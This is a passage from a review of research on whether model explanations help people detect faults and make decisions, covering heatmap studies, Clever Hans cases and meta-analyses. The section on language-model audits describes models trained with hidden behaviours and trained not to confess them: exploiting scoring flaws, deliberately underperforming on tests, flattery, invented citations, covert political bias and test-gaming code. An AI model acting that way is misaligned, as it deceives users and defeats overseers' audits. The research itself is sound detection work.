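In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) repeated the husky task with control groups and added two harder tasks. They recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, analysed results from about 240 for each task, in eight groups of about 30. Mucsányi and colleagues appear to summarise this experiment in their textbook.

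Participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. Six groups saw a heatmap with each image they studied, and each group's heatmaps came from a different method. One group saw no heatmaps, and another saw a placebo, a map of whatever stands out in the picture, computed without the network. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests, so a heatmap could not give away the answer. In the husky task, half of the network's answers were wrong, so people who just named the animal would do no better than chance.

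The table gives the share of the network's answers that participants predicted correctly in the last round, for five of the eight groups.

| Shown with the study images | Huskies and wolves | Leaves of two plant families | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Placebo | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradients | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
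| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Grad-CAM clearly helped people learn that the network relied on the background, and the placebo did not, so the benefit came from the content of the heatmaps. This is better evidence than the original husky experiment. Some methods also helped with the leaves, which Colin and colleagues had chosen because their outlines don't distinguish the two families. No method helped with the foxes, where half of the network's answers were again wrong. Grad-CAM, the most useful method for the wolves, had the lowest overall score for the foxes.

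Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the network's prediction, but not which features of those parts mattered. If heatmaps highlight the ears of two fox species, people still don't know what ear shape the network associates with each species. In support, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked more alike in the two classes. But they measured this on only three tasks, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

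If they are right, a heatmap can reveal a shortcut that appears in a separate part of the image, such as snow, a hospital tag or an arrow. It would help much less with a network that uses the lung area of an X-ray but responds to the sharpness of the image. Colin and colleagues did not ask anyone to decide whether to use the network.

### Would you sell this model?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to imagine that they were quality testers at a company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with a model's answers and one of three kinds of heatmap, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One model was sound, and the others each had a different fault.

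| Model | Median rating with plain gradients | With SmoothGrad | With Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels. They also rejected a model whose top layer had been reset to random values and a model given breeds it had never seen. In all three cases they relied mainly on the model's wrong answers, not the heatmaps. An error metric already counts wrong answers, so the heatmaps added little. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a simulation of the wrong-label test in which an algorithm replaced the human tester. Given the model's prediction, the algorithm detected the fault with over 95% accuracy.

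For the model that relied on the background, most testers reported that the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. Even so, they did not reject this model as firmly as the others, and some still recommended it. Noticing an odd explanation evidently does not always lead people to judge a model unfit for sale.

Adebayo and colleagues point out that the testers may have relied on the model's answers because most people know something about dogs. Someone who cannot tell whether an answer is wrong might pay more attention to the heatmap, but would also know less about what it should highlight.

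### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

In all these experiments the researchers knew what was wrong with the model, but a developer checking a new model usually does not. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, and told only some of them that the model might rely on spurious signals. All the participants rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 to 5, as in the 2020 study.

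This time one group saw no explanations. The others saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or scores from a method called TCAV. TCAV measures how sensitive the network's prediction is to a concept, such as "hospital tag". A person chooses the concept and collects images that contain it.

| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
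|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the flawed model, and that only TCAV led warned participants to reject it. The median ratings can be read slightly more favourably. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave both models a 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the sound model a 4 and the flawed one a 3. These explanations may have raised some doubt about the flawed model. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a company could not decide from that rating whether to sell the model.

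A warning alone was not enough either. Participants who were warned but saw no explanations gave the flawed model a higher median rating than the sound one.

The researchers also compared heatmaps without participants, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. They trained some networks to rely on a tag in the image and checked that others ignored it. On dog photographs with a tag, the plain-gradient heatmaps matched the tag with a score of 0.71 for the flawed networks and 0.76 for the sound ones, so a person who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the network relied on it. For X-rays of hands, the flawed networks scored higher, as expected, but only slightly, at 0.65 against 0.56. When the spurious signal was a blurred background instead of a tag, no method's heatmaps matched it with a score above 0.35, even for networks that relied on it.

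Adebayo and colleagues used a much simpler test to find out which networks were flawed. They added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that the signal marked in training. They called a network flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time. This contrastive test works for blur as well as for tags. Someone who already suspects a particular signal, and can add it to an image, can therefore get a clearer answer from this test than from a heatmap.

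Explanations would be more valuable if they could reveal a fault that nobody suspects, but that is harder. Suppose a hospital tag appears on 2% of X-rays. A developer who looks at 20 heatmaps chosen at random has a 33% chance of seeing any image with the tag (1 − 0.98²⁰). If she suspects the tag, she can look at 20 images that have it. She would also need to suspect the tag to find it with the other methods. TCAV tests only the concepts that someone chooses, and the influential training images reveal the tag only if she starts from an image that has one. In the X-ray experiment, TCAV scores for ordinary concepts such as the wrist and finger joints did not reveal that the network relied on a tag.

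*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations after all, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task. A high score would be encouraging but would not show that people notice the signal or act on it. The quality testers often noticed that a heatmap was odd but still hesitated to act on it.

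### Faults that nobody planted

Researchers have nevertheless found real faults by looking at heatmaps. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) examined two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as horses.

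The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs at each step, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. For horse photographs, the neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carry a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed that such tags set the horse photographs apart from the others.

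Lapuschkin and colleagues then confirmed the suspicion by altering images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older model's "horse" answer but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Using a heatmap to find a possible fault and then a contrastive test to confirm it is probably the best way to combine the two. Lapuschkin and colleagues had no bad test result to prompt them, whereas DeGrave and colleagues already knew that the X-ray networks had failed when they read the heatmaps.

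A tag that appears on a fifth of the horse photographs is easy to find, since anyone who looks at ten horse heatmaps has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. But Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye and missed another fault that was also present in them. The neural network accepts only square images, so a program had filled in the borders of non-square photographs. In aeroplane photographs, these borders were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use them to recognise aeroplanes.

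They found it later with a program that sorts a category's heatmaps into groups of similar ones, so a person can look at each group instead of thousands of images. For the older model's horse category, it produced four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright photographs, tags on wide photographs, and the wooden hurdles used in show jumping. For aeroplanes, the unusual group was the one with the borders. Filling in the borders differently had a strong effect on the network's answers, which confirmed the fault.

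Heatmaps can also reveal odd behaviour that people have to explain by other means. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, which seemed strange. When the researchers watched the games, they saw that the network was nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely, which would have ended the game on a real pinball machine.

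These cases show that experts can discover unsuspected faults from explanations, but not how often they do, because nobody counted the faults that the researchers missed or the odd heatmaps that turned out to mean nothing. No comparison group looked for faults without heatmaps, either.

### Audits of language models

In some exercises, one team of researchers trains a flaw into a language model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such exercises from 2025. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was scored. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough.

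Four teams and one model are too few to compare tools, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat the search many times. The agent's results are indirect evidence about people, but using an agent allows a much larger comparison.

They built 56 versions of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through example conversations in some versions and through 40,000 invented documents describing the model behaving that way in others. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder or a stricter method. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about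 its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, and the agent made 16 runs for each model with each set of tools.

Some tools worked only with text. The agent could write the opening words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or give it raw text to continue outside a conversation. In the versions "with a helper", a second language model supplied many varied prompts. Other tools used the model's internal activity, which makes them more similar to the explanations discussed so far. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break this activity into features that people can name, and activation oracles are language models trained to describe it in words.

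| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs, all models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Conversation and user messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Conversation and opening words, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Conversation and "honesty steering", which alters internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The five interpretability tools, which used the model's internals, improved on plain questioning only for the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents and mildly trained not to confess. They raised the average success rate on that type from 40.2% to 46.9%, but text-based tools with a helper did better. On models trained more strictly against confession, the interpretability tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. On the hardest type, no tool of any kind improved on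 plain questioning by more than 2.1 points.

In individual cases an internal tool made a large difference. One model was selectively sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in one run out of 16 with conversation alone. With sparse autoencoders, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in eight. Raw text with a helper was better still, with 15. (The researchers had used this model while developing their tools, so these numbers may be somewhat flattering.)

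The agent often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder features included some about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The agent had transcript summaries that described exactly this, but it guessed that the model was flattering the user. Sheshadri and colleagues remark that it is easy to check a hypothesis against the evidence but hard to think of the right one among so many.

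Tools could also mislead the agent. Honesty steering often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, and the agent spent its time on those. The success rates understate this problem because every model in the collection has a planted behaviour and the agent works from that premise, so they do not measure how often it would report a hidden flaw in a model that has none.

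## Do explanations help people catch wrong predictions and decide better?

A doctor who gets the pneumonia model's prediction for one patient has to accept or reject it before anyone knows how the patient will do. Researchers have studied such decisions with apartment prices, photographs of faces, reviews and exam questions. In most of these experiments, people did better when they saw a model's prediction, but explaining the prediction added little. In some, explanations made people worse at catching the model's mistakes.

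### Missed mistakes in a model that anyone can read

When people overlook a model's mistake despite a heatmap, the heatmap may not have accurately shown how the model made its prediction. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues avoided this problem by using a linear regression, which can be shown in full as a list of feature weights. They asked online workers to estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the model's help.

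Their first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. One group had no model. Two groups had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and two had a model that used eight features. For each model, one group saw the weights and the other saw only the prediction. Both models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment, and everyone could see all eight features, so any difference between the four groups with a model came from how the researchers presented the model.

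Participants practised on 10 apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of 12 more apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on the ordinary apartments, they did not follow the model significantly more closely than other participants did, even though doing so would have helped because it was more accurate than they were. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see the weights corrected the model's mistake less than people who could not. A developer who measured only forward simulation would have concluded that showing the weights was a good idea.

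Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran three more experiments, with 3,800 participants in all, to find out why. They got much the same results after scaling the prices down to typical American levels, so the high prices in New York were not the reason. Next they asked participants for an estimate before showing them the model, and measured how far each person then moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's prediction − first estimate)

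Someone who raises their estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same for the two-feature model with its weights shown and the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. But people who saw the weights now corrected the predictions for the unusual apartments better than in the earlier experiments. Perhaps they had noticed the odd layout while making their first estimate, before they saw a screen full of numbers.

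The last experiment tested this idea by using the original procedure but showing some participants a note that the apartment had an unusual layout. Without the note, people who saw the weights corrected the mistakes less than people who didn't, as before. The note almost eliminated this difference, which is good evidence that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. The result also suggests a simpler remedy than an explanation, since a program can flag an unusual combination of features without explaining the model.

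The main weakness is that each person in the original procedure saw only two large mistakes, both overestimates for apartments with the same oddity. People might do better with weights on other kinds of mistakes.

### Real, flawed and random heatmaps

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested whether the quality of an explanation matters to the person deciding. They asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs, and doubled the pay of those who did best. The model was a neural network about as good at the task as people. It had beaten earlier human guesses on half the photographs and done worse on the other half.

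Some participants saw a heatmap with each prediction. The same network made all the predictions. The real heatmaps came from applying Integrated Gradients to that network, and mostly highlighted the eyes, lines on the face, and the area around the mouth and nose. The flawed heatmaps came from another network, trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age, and often highlighted the background as well as the face. The random heatmaps were blobs near the edge of the photograph.

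| Participants saw | Average error in years (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 (9.4 to 10.5) |
| Prediction | 8.4 (7.8 to 9.0) |
| Prediction and real heatmap | 8.0 (7.5 to 8.5) |
| Prediction and flawed heatmap | 8.5 (8.0 to 9.1) |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.2) |

The network alone had an average error of 8.5 years. The three kinds of heatmap ranked in the order one would hope for, but none differed from the others or from the prediction alone by a statistically significant amount. The researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of one year, so a benefit of a few months remains possible. Other participants saw a cartoon robot called Pat instead of a heatmap, introduced as an imperfect teammate. Their average error was 8.0 years.

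The flawed and random heatmaps did not significantly lower people's trust, measured by how close their guesses were to the model's predictions. Asked how reasonable and easy to understand the heatmaps were on a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the real ones 5.37, the flawed ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. Some noticed the problem. One described the highlights as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the model had done poorly at recognising faces but went along with its predictions because the ages sounded mostly right.

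The second participant had a point, because the predictions were equally good whatever the heatmap showed. The experiment shows that people barely reacted to bad explanations, but ignoring predictions because of a random heatmap would have made their guesses worse on average.

Chu and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the human guess was better than average and the network's was worse. In these cases, seeing the prediction raised people's error by 1.1 years with or without a real heatmap, so there was no sign that the heatmaps helped people resist a bad prediction. In the opposite cases, where the network could help most, the prediction alone lowered the error by 2.3 years and the prediction with a real heatmap lowered it by 3.2, though this difference was not significant either.

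Heatmaps did help people judge age without the model. The researchers went through 200 of them, tallied the regions that the network used most, and gave this list to participants who saw no predictions. They learned from the list where to look, and their error fell by 1.2 years, compared with 1.8 years for people who saw predictions.

### Explanations compared with confidence scores

Many organisations use a model to raise alerts, for example about possible fraud, and employ people to decide which alerts are genuine. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP explanations help people make this decision. Its two experiments had 159 participants, mostly students, who always saw the model's confidence score, with or without an explanation.

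Weerts and colleagues had 102 undergraduates check ten predictions that particular people earned more than $50,000 a year. The students judged each prediction from five facts about the person, then again after seeing its SHAP explanation. They were right 59% of the time before the explanation and 61% after it. The researchers then used an equivalence test, which can rule out differences above a chosen size, and ruled out any difference larger than five percentage points. This is stronger evidence that the explanations had little or no effect than simply failing to find a difference. But the students had already answered when they saw the explanation, and some may have been reluctant to change their answer.

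The other experiment avoided this by having 57 people judge some predictions with SHAP and different ones without it. The predictions were of Portuguese pupils' mathematics results and used 13 features. There was again no significant difference, but this result is far less informative because the 95% confidence interval is so wide that explanations could have halved the odds of a right answer or multiplied them by 2.6.

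The explanations did affect how people reasoned. For one pupil, 11 of 29 participants who saw a SHAP explanation mentioned absences from school in their reasons, compared with 2 of 20 who didn't. In the written reflections from the income experiment, the students relied most on the facts about the person and then on the confidence score. They took an explanation that matched their intuition as a sign that the prediction was right. If it didn't match, they typically adjusted the confidence score up or down in their heads. People who use explanations this way will become more confident in a wrong prediction whenever the reasons for it look sensible.

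In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked whether explanations can help a person and a model together be more accurate than either alone. They observed that in earlier studies explanations had helped only when the model alone outperformed both the person and the best human-model team, so people would have done best by always accepting the model's answer. They therefore chose models about as accurate as their participants. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from the American law school admission test.

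Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, which came either from LIME or from human experts. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, list the average accuracy for each version:

| Task | People alone | With answer and confidence | With explanations (lowest to highest version) |
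|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82.0% | 89.0% | 87.5% to 89.5% |
| Book reviews | 87.5% | 90.5% | 91.0% to 92.0% |
| Law school questions | 58.0% | 69.5% | 68.0% to 70.0% |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone (complementary performance), but adding explanations did not increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. Explanations from human experts had the same effect, so the result is hard to attribute to LIME. On the law school questions, where all the explanations came from experts, people did about as well with a confidence score instead.

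A confidence score doesn't always help either. Schemmer and colleagues include an experiment by Fügener and colleagues in which people identified dog breeds correctly 79.9% of the time with predictions alone and 80.1% with confidence scores added. In the age experiment, some participants saw the network's top three guesses as a range, which was wider when the network was less certain. Their average error was 8.0 years, the same as with the real heatmaps.

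### Typical examples that exposed mistakes

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, had more success with a different kind of explanation. They recruited 98 native English speakers online to check a network that reads handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Participants saw 36 images, each with the network's answer and three training images as an explanation, and rated how correct the answer was. Half the answers were wrong.

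The standard method chooses the three images closest to the new one in the network's internal representation. This can make a mistake look reasonable. If the network misclassifies a badly written 4 as a 5, the closest images labelled 5 may be untidy ones that look like this 4. Ford and Keane's method instead chooses typical images of the predicted digit.

It first builds a prototype of each digit by taking the median value of every pixel across all the training images of that digit. It then uses LIME, together with a method that measures importance across a whole dataset, to find the regions of the image that matter most for the digit. Finally, it gives each training image N of the predicted digit a score

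L = ρ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

where P is the prototype, Mᵢ is a mask that keeps only region i, and ρ is a constant. The score is low when the image looks like the prototype in the regions that matter, and the participant sees the three images with the lowest scores.

| | Closest images | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong answers (5 = correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Average rating of right answers | 4.35 | 4.33 |
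| Judgements that were right | 65% | 70% |
| Judgements that were wrong | 21% | 17% |
| Time per image | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

(The remaining judgements were presumably in the middle of the scale.)

Typical images made people more suspicious of wrong answers but not of right ones, which is what a check on individual predictions requires. People also worked faster. They did not find typical images more helpful than the closest images, and did not trust the system any more or less.

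Ford and Keane had no group that saw the answers without explanations, so their results show that one set of examples is better than another, but not whether either is better than no examples. Images of centred digits on a clean background are also much easier to summarise in a prototype than most photographs or medical scans.

The formula for choosing examples may explain why the method worked. It does not include the new image, so as written it would choose the same three examples every time the network predicts a particular digit. In effect, participants got a reference card showing what that digit normally looks like. Chen and colleagues had argued that people need outside knowledge of the task to find a model's errors. Typical examples give some of that knowledge to people who can't read Kannada. A printed chart of typical digits might therefore work just as well, but Ford and Keane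 did not test one.

### What the pooled experiments add up to

Experiments differ in so many ways that either side can find one to support its view. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments by converting them to a common scale, usually the standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within the groups vary. In the experiment with plates of food, for example, adding explanations to the predictions raised accuracy by 6 percentage points. The standard deviation was about 12 points, so the standardised mean difference was about 6/12, or 0.5.

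*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles. Every experiment measured accuracy on classification tasks and gave different participants different kinds of help. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues covered nine articles.

| Comparison | Schemmer and colleagues (95% confidence interval) | Haag (95% confidence interval) |
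|---|---|---|
| Explained predictions against no help | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explained predictions against predictions alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| The same, only experiments at low risk of bias | Not calculated | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |

In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues pooled, the standard deviation was mostly between 5 and 15 percentage points. If it is 10, a difference of 0.52 means about five more right decisions in every 100, and a difference of 0.09 means slightly less than one more. With these differences, a randomly chosen person with explained predictions would outscore a randomly chosen person with no help about 64% of the time, but would outscore one with predictions alone only about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no advantage.

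The two comparisons differ because the larger number includes the benefit of the prediction, which a person who is worse at the task than the model can get just by copying its answers. (It would be wrong to subtract 0.09 from 0.52 to get the effect of the prediction, because the two figures come from partly different experiments.)

The overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment for risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants excluded after the fact. The effect of adding explanations was 0.05 in the low-risk experiments, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The comparison with no help did not show this pattern.

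An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.09. These studies usually recruit far fewer, so any one of them is very unlikely to detect it. Those that report a clear benefit or harm therefore either studied unusual conditions or were affected by chance.

Explanations do seem to have different effects under unusual conditions. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval for the true effect, in a new experiment, of showing explanations with predictions rather than predictions alone. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 10 points, that would range from about six fewer correct decisions in 100 to seven more. In Haag's larger collection, a few results accounted for most of the variation. Removing five of them left the average almost unchanged at 0.10, and the remaining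 experiments varied little more than expected by chance.

The type of explanation did not account for the differences. Haag found an effect of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the first was statistically significant, but the three did not differ significantly from one another, so these results are no reason to prefer feature attributions. They are also not strong evidence against Ford and Keane's result, because an average over all explanations by example gives little information about whether some examples are better than others.

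The line between explanations and other information is also unclear. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, while some of the "predictions alone" groups in Haag's analysis saw confidence scores. If these scores help, Haag's figure understates what explanations add to a bare prediction, but it is closer to the comparison a developer would want if their system already shows confidence scores.

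### Falling short of the better partner

A hospital deciding how to use a model can also let the model decide alone or not use it at all. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) compare people working with AI to people alone, and to whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. Their first meta-analysis, from 2024, covered 370 results, mostly from before generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

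The October 2026 update covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies appeared in the earlier analysis. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, so the researchers could include 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second estimate uses only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, so some of the numbers may contain undetected errors.

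The shortfall may also be slightly exaggerated. When a person and an AI are about equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any given experiment, and the team is then compared with a score that luck has raised. Chance could not easily produce a gap when one is much better than the other. The weaker partner then helps only by stepping in at the right moments, and otherwise adds errors. Bansal and colleagues, whose models were about as good as their participants, chose conditions that make it easier for a team to outperform both the person and the AI.

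People often know something the model doesn't, even when they fail to use it well. Chu and colleagues gave a simple decision tree the network's age predictions and the final guesses of people who had seen them. For people who saw only predictions, the tree's average error was 7.1 years, compared with 8.4 for their own guesses. For people who also saw real heatmaps, it was 6.3 years, compared with 8.0. The tree did not help in every group, and was slightly worse for those who had worked with Pat. Where it did help, it was better than the participants at deciding whose answer to use.

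Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people working with AI gained more over people working alone in experiments where the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). This result compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI systems or more suitable tasks, so it does not necessarily contradict Haag's small effect. The gain also includes the benefit of the AI's answer, because it is measured against people alone. They call this analysis exploratory and say that it cannot establish causes. They report no such link when the comparison is with the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

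### Gains from accepting more predictions

The pooled figures for explanations measure accuracy, which can rise even when people catch fewer errors, as in the invented example with 100 predictions. A short calculation shows that a small increase in how often people accept predictions would be enough to produce the real pooled effect.

Suppose a model is right in a share a of yes-or-no cases, and explanations raise the acceptance rate by d for right and wrong predictions alike. People gain d × a right decisions and lose d × (1 − a), so accuracy changes by

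d × a − d × (1 − a) = d(2a − 1)

If the model is right 80% of the time, people's accuracy rises by 0.6 percentage points for each additional percentage point of its predictions they accept, right and wrong alike. An effect of 0.09, or about 0.9 percentage points, would therefore require acceptance to rise by only 1.5 percentage points. Nobody has shown that the pooled effect arises this way, but accuracy figures alone cannot rule it out.

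Some of the experiments point in that direction, including one by Bansal and colleagues and one by van der Waa and colleagues that Schemmer and colleagues describe. In the van der Waa study, people chose insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 73% when they saw examples, which was the largest benefit of explanations in Schemmer and colleagues' comparison, though the groups were small. People with explanations also followed the model's advice significantly more often, whether or not it was correct. In contrast, Alufaisan and colleagues found that people followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, and that explanations did not change this.

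When half of a model's predictions are wrong, 2a − 1 is zero, so people can't raise their share of right judgements just by accepting or rejecting more predictions. Ford and Keane gave participants exactly this mix, which makes their result more convincing than a similar gain with a model that is usually right.

Explanations can also change which mistakes people make while barely changing their accuracy. Carton and colleagues, whose study is also in Schemmer's analysis, asked people to identify toxic comments online. Participants were right 52.5% of the time with predictions alone and between 51.8% and 52.6% with various kinds of highlighting. But with highlighting, they wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments and missed more toxic ones, possibly because they paid less attention to unhighlighted words.

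## Do domain experts check predictions better than lay people?

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, who had little knowledge to check the model's answer against. The case for explanations was about people who have such knowledge, like the doctor who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Fewer researchers have tested professionals on tasks close to their own work. They found that expertise may partly protect people against bad advice, but there is little sign that explanations add to that protection.

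### Fraud analysts

At the online shop that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, a model scores every order from 0 to 1,000 for fraud risk. The system approves orders below 500, declines those above 617, and sends the doubtful ones in between to analysts.

In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Belém and colleagues had earlier given three of these analysts 1,300 past orders from the middle range. The analysts judged 200 orders from the order details alone, another 200 with the model's score as well, and 900 with the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). Each listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it.

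Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts but new orders. They used the real fraud rate of 15% instead of 50% and included the two placebo conditions.

| Analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Fraud caught, first study | Accuracy, second study | Fraud caught, second study | Revenue lost, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% |
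| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% |
| The same with SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% |
| The same with LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% |
| The same with random features | Not tested | Not tested | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| The same with irrelevant features | Not tested | Not tested | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |

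In the first study, the score lowered the analysts' accuracy by 11 percentage points, and the explanations seemed to recover at least half of that loss. Jesus and colleagues, who ran that study, reported that no explanation differed significantly from the score alone, although Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier team reported a statistically significant gain. Jesus and colleagues had designed the experiment to detect differences of 15 points, and the gains they saw were between 5 and 9. Explanations therefore produced an uncertain gain in the first study, and they produced none in the second. Only the effect of the score clearly reversed, lowering accuracy in the first study and raising it by almost 6 points in the second.

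The change in the fraud rate alone can't explain the different results. If the analysts had caught the same share of fraud and blocked the same share of honest orders as in the first study, but with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 72% with the score alone and 78% to 80% with explanations. The explanations would then have looked about as useful as before, so the analysts must have made different decisions.

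Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect the usual amount of fraud may judge badly when half the orders are fraudulent. That would fit the small share of fraud the analysts caught in the first study. In that study they had to accept or decline each order, but in the second they could also pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Chance may have contributed too, since the first study had only 200 orders with the score alone.

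With the weights that the researchers chose after consulting the analysts, the second study's main measure comes to

revenue lost = (0.8 × value of honest orders blocked + 3 × value of fraudulent orders approved) / (4 × value of all honest orders)

Blocking an honest $100 order costs the shop $80 on average, because it has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 in later purchases. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, which covers the refund, the lost goods and the risk of attracting more fraud. The score made analysts more accurate mainly by reducing the cheaper mistake, blocking honest orders. Lost revenue fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, which could easily be due to chance. The score therefore looks more useful when judged by accuracy than by revenue, while explanations improved neither.

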